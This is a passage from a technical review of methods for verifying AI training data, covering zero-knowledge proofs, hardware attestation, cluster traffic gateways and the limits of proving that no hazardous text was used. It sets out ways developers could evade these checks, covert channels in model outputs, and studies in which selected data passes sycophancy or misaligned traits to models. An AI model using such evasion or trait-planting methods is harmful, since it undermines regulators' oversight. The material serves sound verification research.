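Recent systems can handle models with billions of weights because they prove less. In zkLLMPoT, the developer commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts it. Despite the "proof of training" in its full title, zkLLMPoT proves nothing about how the model was trained. The computation needed doesn't depend on the length of the training run. Liang and colleagues put the proving time at 41 to 59 seconds for the models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, based on adding up separately timed operations on synthetic inputs. Their method can't prove that any particular data was left out of training, but it could let a regulator run the memorisation tests described in the previous section without seeing the weights.

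ZKPROV proves a claim about the training data without proving each training step. Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025) use the example of a hospital whose doctors want to know that an answer came from a model trained on approved patient records. An authority signs a description of the dataset, and the proof links the answer to that dataset and to the model's committed weights. The proof can be generated in less than a second.

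ZKPROV, by Namazi and colleagues, offers a statistical guarantee that the claimed dataset was part of the model's training. This does not rule out other data, although the team elsewhere describes the stronger goal of models trained only on authorised data. A model trained on the approved records and a thousand forbidden papers would still meet the guarantee. ZKPROV's commitment scheme also starts from a secret number that somebody has to destroy, because anyone who kept it could forge proofs.

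Liao and colleagues do prove the training arithmetic with VeriLoRA, published in 2026 and first released as zkLoRA. It covers LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by freezing its original weights and training two thin matrices for each selected layer, whose product is added to that layer's weights. For a layer of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, two matrices of rank 8 together have 65,536 weights, 1/256 as many as the layer itself. The proof must still cover the calculation through the frozen layers, but it covers far fewer weight updates.

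Liao and colleagues tested VeriLoRA on one training step with a single example. Proving the step took 122 seconds for a model with 3 billion weights and 249 seconds for one with 13 billion, and the commitments took another 156 and 554 seconds. Checking took less than four seconds. However, the proof covers only the calculations on a batch the developer has already drawn. It doesn't show where the batch came from, so a developer could train on undeclared data, such as a forbidden paper, and still produce a valid proof. The soundness of both VeriLoRA and zkLLMPoT also depends on discrete logarithms being hard to compute, so someone with a large quantum computer could forge proofs in either system.

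*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) adds the missing link between the proof and the data. Before training, the developer publishes the root of a Merkle tree in which each leaf combines an example with its source, licence, policy labels and a hash of the preprocessing code. It also publishes hashes of the starting model and the training rules. The proof for each training step must then show that every example in the batch belongs to the tree. In public mode, a shared seed determines which examples are used, so the verifier can identify them. In private mode, the developer proves membership without revealing which examples it used. This added 6.4% to the proving time.

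The system can also enforce quotas. Suppose the rules allow 600 medical examples in each pass over the data. Each time training draws one, a committed counter goes up by one, and the developer can't complete the proof if the counter passes 600. The counter relies on labels that somebody attached to the examples, so a virology paper labelled "general" wouldn't count toward the medical quota.

By design, the proof excludes undeclared data from the fine-tuning run. But it starts from an existing model, identified only by its hash, and does not cover how that model was trained.

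The tolerances are another weakness. To allow for fixed-point rounding and an approximate softmax, the proof accepts each updated weight if it falls within a set distance of the correct value. The default allowance for softmax alone is 0.003, which is larger than a normal update, because AdamW moves a weight by roughly the learning rate, often around 0.0001 in LoRA training. If the allowance applies to every weight at every step, as the acceptance rule implies, a developer could hide a different update inside it. The team may have intended a tighter rule, which the guarantee requires.

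The reported speeds are also hard to assess. Akgül and colleagues give 16.8 seconds per step at rank 8, with 64 examples in a batch, whereas Liao and colleagues needed 278 seconds to prove and commit to one example on their smallest model. Akgül and colleagues don't name their base model in the experimental setup, so a smaller model might explain some of the gap.

### Proving a sample of a full-scale run

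LoRA changes only a small set of weights, and most of what a language model knows comes from the original pre-training run. To cover pre-training, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving randomly chosen parts of it. The procedure would go as follows:

1. The developer publishes the combined commitment described earlier, which fixes the training specification, the dataset and the starting weights.
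2. The auditor picks random examples from the committed dataset. The developer trains on them for one step and proves that step, with a Merkle path for each example. This first-step or "genesis" proof ties the specification to something the developer's GPUs really run. The developer can't prepare a result in advance because it doesn't know which examples the auditor will pick.
3. At every later step, the GPUs hash six intermediate results for each layer, such as its input and output. The developer publishes the hashes in a chain.
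4. A device that the auditor has installed on the cables between the machines hashes the traffic passing through them.
5. When training ends, the auditor signs the last link of the chain. Only then does it reveal a random seed that it committed to before the run. The seed determines which steps, layers and numbers to check.
6. For each selected step, the developer reloads the weights, repeats the calculation, and proves that the selected numbers agree with the published hashes.

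The network device is needed because the developer produces all the other evidence. Without it, a developer could train one model while publishing hashes from an invented run. Machines that train a model together must exchange intermediate results at every step, and if the training is deterministic, repeating a step reproduces the same messages. In the team's worked example, a two-layer network runs on two machines. The proof recomputes one output of the first layer, a 16-bit number, and checks that it appears both in the developer's Merkle tree and at the right place in the message the device recorded.

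The device cannot see traffic between GPUs inside one machine. The team also has no settled way to match the bytes on a cable to the numbers in a model, because the communication software rearranges them. The team suggests using network cards that sign their own reports, an easier but weaker option that would rely on hardware attestation.

Since the matrix shortcut doesn't work on rounded numbers, the auditor also samples within each step, picking 4,605 random entries from a typical matrix product. The proof recomputes only those entries. If 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing them all is 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰. For the 405-billion-weight Llama model, sampling cuts the work from about 5.5 × 10¹⁸ constraints per step to 2.6 × 10¹³. At the assumed speed, 1,024 GPUs would need about seven hours per step instead of about 170 years.

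Many of the curved functions are easier to handle in this design than in the fixed-point systems, because the 16-bit format has only 65,536 possible values and one table can list the output for every input. The developer can also keep the model's architecture secret, because the auditor sees only a hash of the specification. Allen and colleagues note that many other systems hide the weights but reveal the architecture.

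### Measured costs and estimated costs

The team measured how much making training deterministic slowed it down for a Llama model with 7 billion weights on eight H100 GPUs. Training was 1.6% slower with sequences of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% slower with 4,096 and 8.2% slower with 8,192.

The 2 to 10% overhead for the 405-billion-weight model is an estimate. It applies percentages from a smaller model to one 58 times larger, then adds 0.5 to 1.5% for hashing. The hashing code now adds 1.6 to 3.3%, so this assumes that someone will write a faster version. The estimate also leaves out a further slowdown in runs that split each layer across the GPUs in a machine, as large runs commonly do. The deterministic settings now available for such runs cut communication bandwidth by 64 to 89%, although the team expects most of the resulting delay to overlap with other work.

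The proving cost is also an estimate. The team budgets about $326,000 for a mix of small and large checks on a $100 million training run, but it has not yet measured the number of constraints per operation or the proving speed that figure assumes.

The team expects a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months of June 2026, or around mid-2029. That depends on progress with thirteen open problems. The team considers the riskiest to be proving backpropagation, the backward pass through the network that computes the gradient. According to the paper's outlook, nobody has done this for a model with a million weights or more. Kaizen did it for ten million weights in fixed-point arithmetic, so a proof that matches the GPU's own rounding is what remains to be demonstrated. If there is a fundamental obstacle to that, the team would have to redesign the protocol.

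Even a successful proof of concept would leave out reinforcement learning and mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which use only part of the network for each token.

### A test for undeclared data

Suppose a developer trains on a times as much data as it declared. Then a fraction 1/a of the inputs come from the declared dataset. The auditor picks a random position in the run and asks the developer to open the committed input there, with a Merkle path to the dataset's root. A declared input has a path and an undeclared one does not. All of Q independent openings will land on declared inputs with probability a^−Q, so

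P(detection) = 1 − a^−Q.

If training used twice the declared data, seven openings detect it with probability 1 − 1/128, or 99.2%. Two openings detect ten times the declared data with 99% probability, and 49 detect 10% more than declared with the same probability. The test works well for its purpose of catching developers who understate how much computing power they used.

Random openings work badly for detecting small additions. Adding 250 documents (a later section explains why this number matters) to one billion makes a equal to 1.00000025, and detecting them with 99% probability would take about 18 million openings. One GPU could prove that many Merkle paths in about eight hours, at the team's figure of roughly 1,500 constraints per path. But that many random openings would involve nearly all of the run's 2.2 million steps. The developer would have to store or recreate the inputs for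 almost the whole run, whereas the team's storage plan keeps the weights for only the latest 100 steps.

The formula also assumes that the developer committed to the inputs it used. A dishonest developer could commit to an approved document at some step and train on a forbidden one instead. The opening would still succeed, because the approved document has a valid path. To expose the switch, the auditor would have to select that step and demand a proof of its calculations, or compare them with the recorded network traffic.

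Random checks of whole steps also have the weakness described in the previous section, because a developer can concentrate its forbidden data in a few steps. All 250 documents fit into a single batch of the size used for GPT-2, and 1,000 random checks among 2.2 million steps have only about a 0.05% chance of including the step that used that batch. The team estimates that proving all the layers of one step costs about $14,000, so 1,000 checks would cost $14 million and proving every step would cost about $31 billion.

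## Can hardware vouch for the training run?

A cryptographic proof of every step of a large training run would cost billions of dollars. A chip with a built-in signing key can sign a statement about the whole run in a fraction of a second, but the verifier then has to trust the companies that made the chip and whoever has physical access to it.

### How a chip signs a statement about training

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer where other software, including the operating system, can't read or change a running program's memory. The hardware can also sign a report of which program is running so that someone far away can check it, which is called remote attestation. Asokan, in *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations*, describes what the verifier receives as a "certificate showing that something came from software with a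 certain hash".

PAL\*M, the system in which Chantasantitam and colleagues used multiset hashing, runs on an Intel processor with an NVIDIA H100 GPU. To attest a training run, it goes through these steps:

1. The developer's machine starts a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. Intel's TDX module, a small program that the processor keeps isolated, hashes the contents of the virtual machine (its image).
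2. The virtual machine sets up an encrypted connection to the GPU and obtains a signed report on the GPU's firmware and settings.
3. The training program hashes its data and settings as it reads them, trains the model, and hashes the finished weights.
4. The program passes these hashes to the TDX module, which adds the hash of the image. The processor attaches a code computed with a key that no software can read, so any later change to the report would show.
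5. Another Intel program, the quoting enclave, checks the code and signs the report.
6. The verifier checks the signature against Intel's certificates and the GPU report against NVIDIA's reference values, then compares the remaining hashes with the ones it expects.

The signed statement looks roughly like this:

Sign(H(image), "training", H(settings), H(architecture), H(tokeniser), F(D), H(W), GPU report, challenge)

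F(D) is the fingerprint of the dataset and W is the finished weights. The challenge is a value sent with the request, such as a time stamp, which stops the developer from passing off an old statement as a new one. A verifier who accepts the statement is trusting:

- Intel, to have built the processor correctly and kept its signing keys safe;
- NVIDIA, for the same things in the GPU;
- whoever reviewed the image, because its hash identifies the program without showing what the program does;
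- the authority that approved the dataset, because nothing in these steps examines the text;
- whoever guards the machine.

The membership claim depends heavily on the reviewer, who has to confirm that the program can't train on anything it hasn't hashed. In Laminator, an earlier system, the developer lists the files that the program may open. The system checks files marked "trusted" against a hash but doesn't check those marked "allowed". One allowed file full of virology papers would be enough to invalidate the claim, although a careful reviewer would see it in the list.

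If the program is sound, the statement covers every step of the run, so it would rule out even a single hidden batch, which random checks would probably miss.

### From small classifiers to language models

In *Laminator* (2024), Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues used SGX, an older Intel technology that protects a single program rather than a virtual machine. They trained six small models to classify census records, photographs of faces and film reviews. Hashing and signing added at most 0.32% to the training time, in a run that lasted 11 seconds. But SGX works only on the main processor, so training was slow. A film-review model with 2 million weights took 59 hours to train, and the largest model they tested had 14.7 million weights.

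Duddu and colleagues rely on outside certifiers for facts that hardware can't measure, such as where a dataset came from. They also point out that attestation shows which computation took place, not whether it was the right one. For example, a developer can attest that it trained with a privacy technique even if the code for that technique has a bug. A program that filters training data may have a bug too, and attestation wouldn't reveal it.

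PAL\*M extends the approach to language models. Besides training, it covers preparing a dataset, computing statistics about it, fine-tuning, quantization (storing weights at lower precision), evaluation, single answers and whole chat sessions. Each statement contains hashes of the operation's inputs and outputs, so a verifier can link the statements. In principle, a regulator could trace a chatbot's answer back through the fine-tuned model, the original model and the tokenised data to an approved corpus.

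Chantasantitam and colleagues measured the following times for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. In tests that used a dataset, the data stayed on disk.

| Operation | Time without attestation | Time with attestation | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 258 minutes | 262 minutes | 1.4% |
| Quantization | 774 seconds | 813 seconds | 5% |
| Multiple-choice evaluation | 7.8 minutes | 8.8 minutes | 13% |
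| Chat session of 50 prompts | 227 seconds | 256 seconds | 13% |
| Single-answer test | 15 seconds | 43 seconds | 198% |

The paper's abstract gives an overhead below 11% for common operations. This is slightly optimistic, since its tables go up to 11.4% and the percentages are shares of the total time rather than increases over the time without attestation. In the chat and single-answer tests, nearly all the extra time went on hashing the 15-gigabyte model, which an operator could presumably do once and then reuse the result. The comparison also leaves out the overhead of the protected environment itself, because the runs without attestation used it too.

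The overhead for training is small enough that it is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Scale may be a bigger one. The experiments used one GPU, whereas large runs use thousands, and the team leaves open how to combine statements from many machines when some may be compromised.

### What the formal check covers

The team also checked PAL\*M's protocol with the Tamarin prover, which searches a mathematical model of a protocol for any sequence of messages that would let an attacker break a stated rule. In the team's model, the attacker controls the network, the disk and the software that manages the virtual machines.

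Tamarin confirmed that the attacker never learns the secret keys, that a verifier accepts a statement only if the quoting enclave signed it, and that the reported output came from the stated operation on the stated inputs. These properties held for four versions of the protocol, covering public and private outputs and data held in memory or on disk. Checking each version took less than 90 seconds.

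The check covers the exchange of messages, not the training software. The model represents training as an abstract function that turns inputs into outputs, so it would not reveal a back door in the real training code. It also assumes that hashes and signatures are unbreakable, that Intel's components work as described, and that the GPU is the one the virtual machine started with. In the model, the program reads records from disk in numerical order, but real training usually shuffles them, so the check doesn't show whether a run used the order its seed determines.

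### Physical access

PAL\*M's threat model excludes physical attacks and side channels (unintended leaks of information through effects such as timing). Researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on hardware of this kind.

This exclusion is a bigger problem for a regulator than for most customers. A hospital that rents protected machines from a cloud company mainly worries about hackers and careless staff, and the cloud company has little to gain from attacking its own hardware. An AI developer with its own data centre has the machines, plenty of time to attack them and possibly a motive to do so. The regulator could require the developer to train on machines that an independent company owns and guards. Google and Microsoft already rent out GPUs with these protections.

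The developer already knows its own data and weights, so the hardware only has to prevent tampering and doesn't have to keep them secret from anyone inside the data centre. VerifiableFL, the federated-learning system by Guo and colleagues, uses protected environments that guarantee integrity but do not try to provide secrecy. Duddu and colleagues similarly argue that a side channel leaking the training data would not undermine their statements. A leaked signing key would undermine them, because whoever had it could sign a false statement about any run.

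Atlas, which Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller published in 2025, uses protected hardware to document a model's history. Each organisation that processes a dataset or a model attests to the inputs and outputs and publishes the attestation in a public log. But Chantasantitam and colleagues point out that Atlas doesn't cover what happens on the GPU. It also hashes whole files, so when training draws records at random, the data could change after it is checked and before it is used (a time-of-check to time-of-use gap). Atlas therefore seems better suited to tracking files between organisations than to proving what happened during training.

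### Chips that refuse to run

These systems produce evidence about a run that has already happened. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes GPUs that would not start a forbidden run. Every program would come with a formal proof that it meets a published specification, and the GPU would check the proof before running the program. Checking such a proof is easy, even though finding one can be very hard. A complete proof checker for Metamath, a system for formal mathematics, takes about 300 lines of code. An AI could therefore write both the program and the proof, as long as people understood the specification and the checker.

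Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work into discovering an algorithm, specifying what the program must do, writing the program, and proving that it meets the specification. In 2023 they thought the last two steps were the hard ones. AI systems have since become much better at both, so more of the remaining difficulty lies in the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to stay in charge of the specification, with help from AI.

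They also expect that the AI systems people eventually deploy this way will not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. Training data is an easier case because the program that trains a neural network is ordinary code, and someone can prove what data it reads without understanding the resulting network.

For example, a GPU could store the authority's public key and refuse to train on a batch unless:

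- the authority has signed the corpus root r;
- every block in the batch has a valid Merkle path to r;
- the data loader has an attested hash that appears on an approved list.

Checking a batch of 480 blocks from the billion-document corpus would require about 14,900 hashes, which should take one processor core a few milliseconds. The signed root would have to cover token blocks, and a separate proof would have to cover the conversion of documents into those blocks.

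Nobody knows how to write a similar rule for "this text contains no hazardous biology". The chip could run the classifier C and refuse any document that scored too high, but this would enforce the classifier claim, not the content claim. Tegmark and Omohundro respond to the general objection that some properties are hard to specify by arguing that provable safety is worth having even for the easy ones, such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. Their argument is a good reason to build such chips, but it doesn't make the content claim easier to specify.

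Later work on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) develops the idea of building updatable rules into AI hardware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) lists related designs, including tamper-proof accelerator enclosures and chips that monitor an accelerator's memory traffic. A monitor with access to the data reaching the accelerator could check it against an approved root, but it would have the same difficulty with the text's meaning.

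### When rival governments distrust each other's chips

A regulator may be content to trust Intel and NVIDIA, but a government checking whether a rival is secretly training military AI probably wouldn't trust chips the rival might have tampered with. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper for the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doubts that rival states would expect commercial chip makers to withstand foreign governments, or even their own. Tampering during manufacture can be almost impossible to find, even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have failed with all but extremely simple chips.

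Cankaya and colleagues avoid this problem by monitoring the cables that connect an AI cluster to the outside world. Their gateway device hashes the contents of all traffic in both directions and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The developer keeps the original data, and the verifier can later demand that the data behind any hash be examined in a secure facility.

The verifier has to trust the processor that computes the hashes, but the developer doesn't. An optical splitter, which can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together, gives the developer a copy of everything the processor sends out. The developer can recompute the hashes and confirm that the processor is sending nothing else. Both sides can inspect the splitter because it contains no electronics.

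The developer could also try to hide messages in the parts of network traffic that the hashes don't cover. To prevent this, the gateway sends packets on a fixed schedule and overwrites the header fields that a sender could normally choose. Some of these fields need unpredictable values that neither side controls. Each side therefore commits to a secret number before either reveals theirs, and the gateway then combines the two numbers bit by bit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. If the developer chose 0110 and the verifier chose 1011, the result is 1101. The result is random as long as at least one side chose its number at random.

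The developer could still hide information in a model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could escape detection. With 200,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that comes to 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the model's output exactly reproducible would remove most of this channel.

Nobody has built the gateway yet. The team expects a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months. The gateway would need guards and sensors around the building, because a hidden radio or an extra cable would bypass it.

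### Checking what enters the building

The gateway is meant to stop the results of secret work from leaving, but a verifier checking a membership claim would be more concerned with incoming data. The team leaves covert incoming messages for future work because users' prompts and files can contain almost anything. A set of 250 hazardous documents of 1,000 tokens each would take up about a megabyte, which a 100-gigabit-per-second link carries in less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

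A cluster used only for training would be easier to check, because it needs to receive little besides the corpus and its software. Hashing the billion-document corpus takes about an hour, so the verifier could account for every incoming byte instead of sampling. If the only text that entered the cluster was approved, the developer could not have trained on forbidden papers there, whatever happened at each training step. This seems a promising way to establish exclusivity, although neither paper proposes it and forbidden text could still be hidden in the software or starting weights.

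It would also require evidence that no forbidden text was inside the building at the start. Cankaya describes a method that could provide this. The verifier fills a machine's memory and disks with random data that can't be compressed, then asks for randomly chosen pieces of it. A machine that answers correctly, and too quickly to have fetched the data from elsewhere, has no room left for anything else. The check would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers and hours for their disks. Experiments with the method are still at an early stage.

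### Repeating the work without sharing secrets

Cankaya also sets out how rival states could examine the data behind the hashes. The verifier picks a random sample of hashes, and the developer enters the matching data into an isolated computing facility inside its own data centre. The facility has at least three small clusters with different hardware and software, including one trusted by the developer, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each cluster repeats the declared work, and a verdict leaves the facility only if all of them agree.

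Repeating AI workloads requires fast GPUs, which are too complex for anyone to secure fully. Each side therefore pairs its GPUs with a much simpler computer that it trusts. This computer gives the GPUs the declared inputs but withholds the declared result, so a compromised GPU can't just copy it. The simple computer then compares the GPUs' result with the declared one.

The system is meant to work with existing AI hardware and, ideally, to cost less than 1% as much as the hardware it monitors. It would be harder to use for training than for serving customers, because a monitored unit that serves customers can be as small as a few hundred accelerators, and the heavy traffic between them never crosses a monitored cable. For training, either the unit has to include the whole cluster or the devices have to capture that heavy traffic, probably by sampling it.

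Cankaya argues that random checks can deter a state that wants its cheating to stay secret, because one detection is enough to expose it. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection times the penalty for getting caught exceeds the expected gain. This works well against a state that breaks the rules every day, but less well against a developer who puts all its forbidden text in one batch. If random checks have about a 0.05% chance of finding that batch, as in the previous section's example, the penalty would have to be roughly 2,000 times the gain. A hardware fault can also produce the same mismatch as cheating, so the two states would have to agree beforehand on how to investigate a failed check.

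Cankaya acknowledges that rules for judging questions of meaning, such as what a piece of AI work was for, can be hard to write as a program. For these questions, the isolated facility would instead run inspection software, possibly including AI agents. Because the hashes commit the developer to its original data, the verifier could re-examine the same data years later with better software.

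## Why can't the absence of hazardous text be proved in the same way?

Even if the methods in the previous sections show a regulator exactly which documents a model trained on, the regulator still has to determine whether any of them is hazardous. Software can inspect every document, but it needs a definition of "hazardous", and nobody has one precise enough to use in a proof.

### Rice's theorem is not the obstacle

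Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, does not explain why the absence of hazardous text can't be proved, because it concerns what programs do when they run and not what documents mean. An example is whether a program ever prints the word "virus". The theorem says that no procedure can answer such a question correctly for every possible program, unless the answer is the same for all of them. Textbooks call these properties of programs "semantic", which makes the theorem sound as if it also covers the meaning of documents.

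A document is a finite string that nobody has to run, and a corpus is a finite list of documents. If a test is fully specified and always finishes on a single document, a computer can apply it to every document in a corpus of 2³⁰ and stop. For a fixed corpus, a trivial program can even give the right answers, if there are right answers. The program is a 134-megabyte table with one bit per document, 1 for hazardous and 0 for harmless, but nobody knows which table is correct.

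The theorem could matter if the corpus contained computer code and the rule depended on what that code might ever do. Even then, the regulator could instead ask what the code does in its first million steps, which a computer can find out.

### Three harmless documents

Most biosecurity experts would presumably let a model be trained on a review article about vaccines, an undergraduate textbook chapter on viruses, and a history of an outbreak. A formal definition of "hazardous" has to leave out these texts and still cover a protocol for making a pathogen.

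A rule against naming dangerous pathogens would block all three, along with a lot of journalism, and would miss a protocol that used a code name. A rule against laboratory instructions would allow the history but block the textbook, which teaches methods that thousands of students practise every year. The vaccine review is harder to classify because it gives no instructions but explains how researchers weakened a virus, which partly reveals what made the virus dangerous. The regulator could limit the rule to text detailed enough to help somebody cause harm, but would then have to define "enough" and "help" too.

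Two experts could agree on every fact about the vaccine review and still disagree about whether it is hazardous. They could not settle the disagreement by repeating a calculation.

The regulator could define a document as hazardous if three of five named experts say it is. That definition is exact, and a developer could prove compliance by producing the experts' signatures. But the proof would only establish what the experts said, not whether the documents are hazardous, and the experts could never read a billion documents. A classifier could replace them, but its verdicts could also be wrong about which documents are hazardous.

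### The same document, different readers

A document's hazard also depends on its reader, R, and on everything else the reader can get hold of, K, so H(d, R, K) would be more accurate than H(d). A trained virologist learns nothing new from a description of a standard method, and someone who has never worked in a laboratory may find it useless. It could help someone with intermediate experience a great deal if they are missing exactly that step.

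Training a model on the document changes R, because the model can explain the text to anyone who asks and answer their follow-up questions. K changes over time. A paper that leaves out a crucial step might be harmless for years, until somebody publishes the step elsewhere. A true content claim could therefore become false even though the corpus, its Merkle root and any certificate based on that root stayed the same.

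### Facts scattered across documents

The content claim also applies to documents one at a time, but a set of harmless documents can teach something that none of them states. Treutlein and colleagues (2024) address this problem in *Connecting the Dots*. They point out that a developer might delete every statement of a hazardous fact but leave indirect evidence for it in descriptions of standard laboratory protocols.

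Researchers tested the idea with harmless facts. In one experiment they fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on distances between cities, such as the 16,900 km between Sydney and "City 50337". City 50337 was Paris, but no document said so, and every known city in the data was at least 2,000 km from the hidden one. In principle, one distance places the city on a circle, a second leaves at most two possible points, and a third usually decides between them. The model was trained on 5,045 noisy examples for each of five hidden cities. Afterwards it could often say which city or country a code number stood for and what people ate there, without being given the distances in the prompt or writing out any reasoning.

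The model did worse when the team put up to 200 of the examples in its prompt instead of training on them. This suggests the model had worked out the city during training rather than by recalling distances when asked. In another task, models trained only on a mathematical function's inputs and outputs could write down its definition.

Treutlein and colleagues call the ability unreliable, especially in smaller models, and GPT-3.5 never learned some of the functions. Later work also suggests that the ability is real but unreliable. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), GPT-4o first learned facts about invented chatbots and then inferred which of them had produced some later training examples, but the smaller GPT-4o mini failed. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that the same mechanism produces both sound and false conclusions, because models link concepts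 that occur together whether or not one causes the other. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) reports that fine-tuning of this kind often amounts to adding one fixed vector to the model's internal activity. If so, fine-tuning may be moving the model towards a concept it already has, such as Paris, and assembling a procedure that nobody had written down might be much harder.

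Current models still have trouble combining remembered facts without writing out their reasoning. *ImplicitHop* (2026) reports tests of DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with step-by-step reasoning switched off. The models correctly answered 37 to 64% of questions that combined two remembered facts, and at most 12% of those that combined four or more, although they knew every fact involved. When the facts were in the prompt, they correctly answered at least 94% of questions that combined up to three. These results are only modestly reassuring, because a model that is allowed to reason in writing can presumably recall the facts one by one and combine them.

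Research on unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a trained model, has run into the same problem. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) gives the example of a model that has "forgotten" that Mount Fuji is a volcano but retains the facts that Mount Fuji has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) proposes an exact standard for such cases: the target fact must not be deducible from the facts the model retains, using a stated set of rules. For example, removing only the fact that Xavier is Ana's father doesn't meet the standard if the model retains the facts that Camila is Ana's mother and Xavier is Camila's husband, and the rules include one that a mother's husband is the father.

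A developer could prove a claim of this kind about a corpus, as long as the facts were as tidy as a family tree. The proof would hold only relative to R, though, and nobody has a complete set of rules for what a biologist could deduce from a billion documents. (The rule about fathers isn't even always true.)

Checking every combination of documents directly is impractical. A billion-document corpus contains about 5.8 × 10¹⁷ pairs, which would take 18 years to test at a billion pairs a second. Testing every set of three at that speed would take more than six billion years. The obstacle here is computing time, and still not Rice's theorem, because the number of tests is finite.

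### Traits that leave no visible trace

Training data can also change a model in ways unrelated to the text's meaning. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this effect subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, something like "You are obsessed with cats" and have it continue lists of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. They then train a second model, the student, on the numbers alone. The student sometimes develops a preference for cats too.

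The original experiments filtered the numbers strictly. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that the filter discarded 23 to 38% of the number data, and that traits also passed through computer code and written reasoning. No reader or classifier looking for cats would flag the sequence 845, 778, 982, because it contains nothing about cats.

To investigate what carries the trait, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, counted how often a biased teacher began its lists with each number. They then took lists from an unbiased model and replaced every number with a random draw that matched those frequencies. In small Pythia models, the resulting lists still produced 40 to 92% of the original effect. In four larger models from the OLMo family, they produced only 5 to 36%. In some models, then, slightly overusing certain numbers is enough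 to pass on much of a preference, and nobody could detect that from a single list.

Researchers disagree about how widely the effect occurs. Cloud and colleagues thought that teacher and student probably had to start from the same weights. Blank and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found no transfer between an OLMo model and a Qwen model in either direction, for cats, dogs or tigers. Tang and colleagues found transfer between models with different starting weights, data, sizes and designs, but it was much weaker. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any student in the control group, with a median gain of 35 percentage points. Between Pythia and OLMo, 14% did, with a median gain of 2.5 points. This may be compatible with what Blank and colleagues found, because Tang and colleagues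 searched a wide range of training settings for any sign of transfer. Tang and colleagues also saw the effect when they retrained all of a model's weights, so it isn't purely a product of LoRA, contrary to what the title of the paper by Nief and colleagues suggests.

A variant that doesn't require matching models is more worrying for a regulator. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes experiments with an existing public dataset, in which each item is a prompt x with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. A selection method scores each item by how much a biasing instruction s, such as one to flatter the user, strengthens a model's preference for y⁺:

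w = [log p(y⁺|x, s) − log p(y⁻|x, s)] − [log p(y⁺|x) − log p(y⁻|x)]

If the model normally assigns y⁺ twice the probability of y⁻, and six times the probability when given the instruction, then w = log 6 − log 2, or about 1.1. The researchers kept the highest-scoring items and used them to train five models, four of which were unrelated to the scoring model. All five showed more of the targeted trait, which was sycophancy in some runs and misaligned behaviour in others.

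Nobody wrote or altered any text in this experiment. A developer could select from an approved corpus in the same way, and the membership claim would still be true. A regulator worried about such selection would have to approve the choice of documents as well as the documents.

These experiments passed on preferences and dispositions, and none of them suggests that a model could learn technical knowledge, such as a laboratory protocol, from lists of numbers. The traits can also sometimes be detected. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports the effect in eight new training tasks, along with a method that identified and prevented the transfer without harming performance on the tasks. But success at detecting a preference, such as a fondness for whales, is weak evidence that the method would detect everything. Theorists have also shown, under cryptographic assumptions,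 that someone can disguise harmful text so that no filter with much less computing power than the intended reader can recognise it.

### Can a proof reach the world at all?

Andrew Dickson made a broader version of this objection in 2024, in a critique of provable safety aimed mainly at Tegmark and Omohundro and at Dalrymple and colleagues. He argued that proofs work on systems of symbols with complete rules, and that we have no such rules for the parts of the world where AI might do harm. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers formally checked that bugs would not make its onboard software fail, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, mostly for reasons other than software.

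Dickson's main example is biology. He argued that to prove a new virus can't harm people, you would have to simulate the virus in a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. He thought text was harder still. Whether a chatbot's answer misinforms anyone depends on who receives it and what they do with it, so the modeller wouldn't know which person's mind to simulate.

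Dickson accepted that AI would help to find proofs, but he expected it to help much less with modelling the world and writing specifications. So far he has been right, since nobody has used AI to produce a formal definition of hazardous biology.

In the discussion that followed, one defender of provable safety replied that Dickson was attacking a proposal nobody had made, since Dalrymple and colleagues had suggested DNA synthesizers that cannot make certain pathogens, not simulations of whole bodies. Another pointed out that their framework allows a proven limit on the probability of harm and doesn't require a guarantee of zero. Dickson answered that the most interesting applications involve adversaries, who look for the rare failures, so the limit would have to be very close to zero.

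Omohundro argued that a proof doesn't always require a simulation. You can prove that a weight on an ideal spring conserves energy, and so work out a limit on how far it can move, without calculating its path. This fairly corrects Dickson's argument about simulating bodies. The approach helps less with documents, because nobody has found a conserved quantity that limits what readers can learn.

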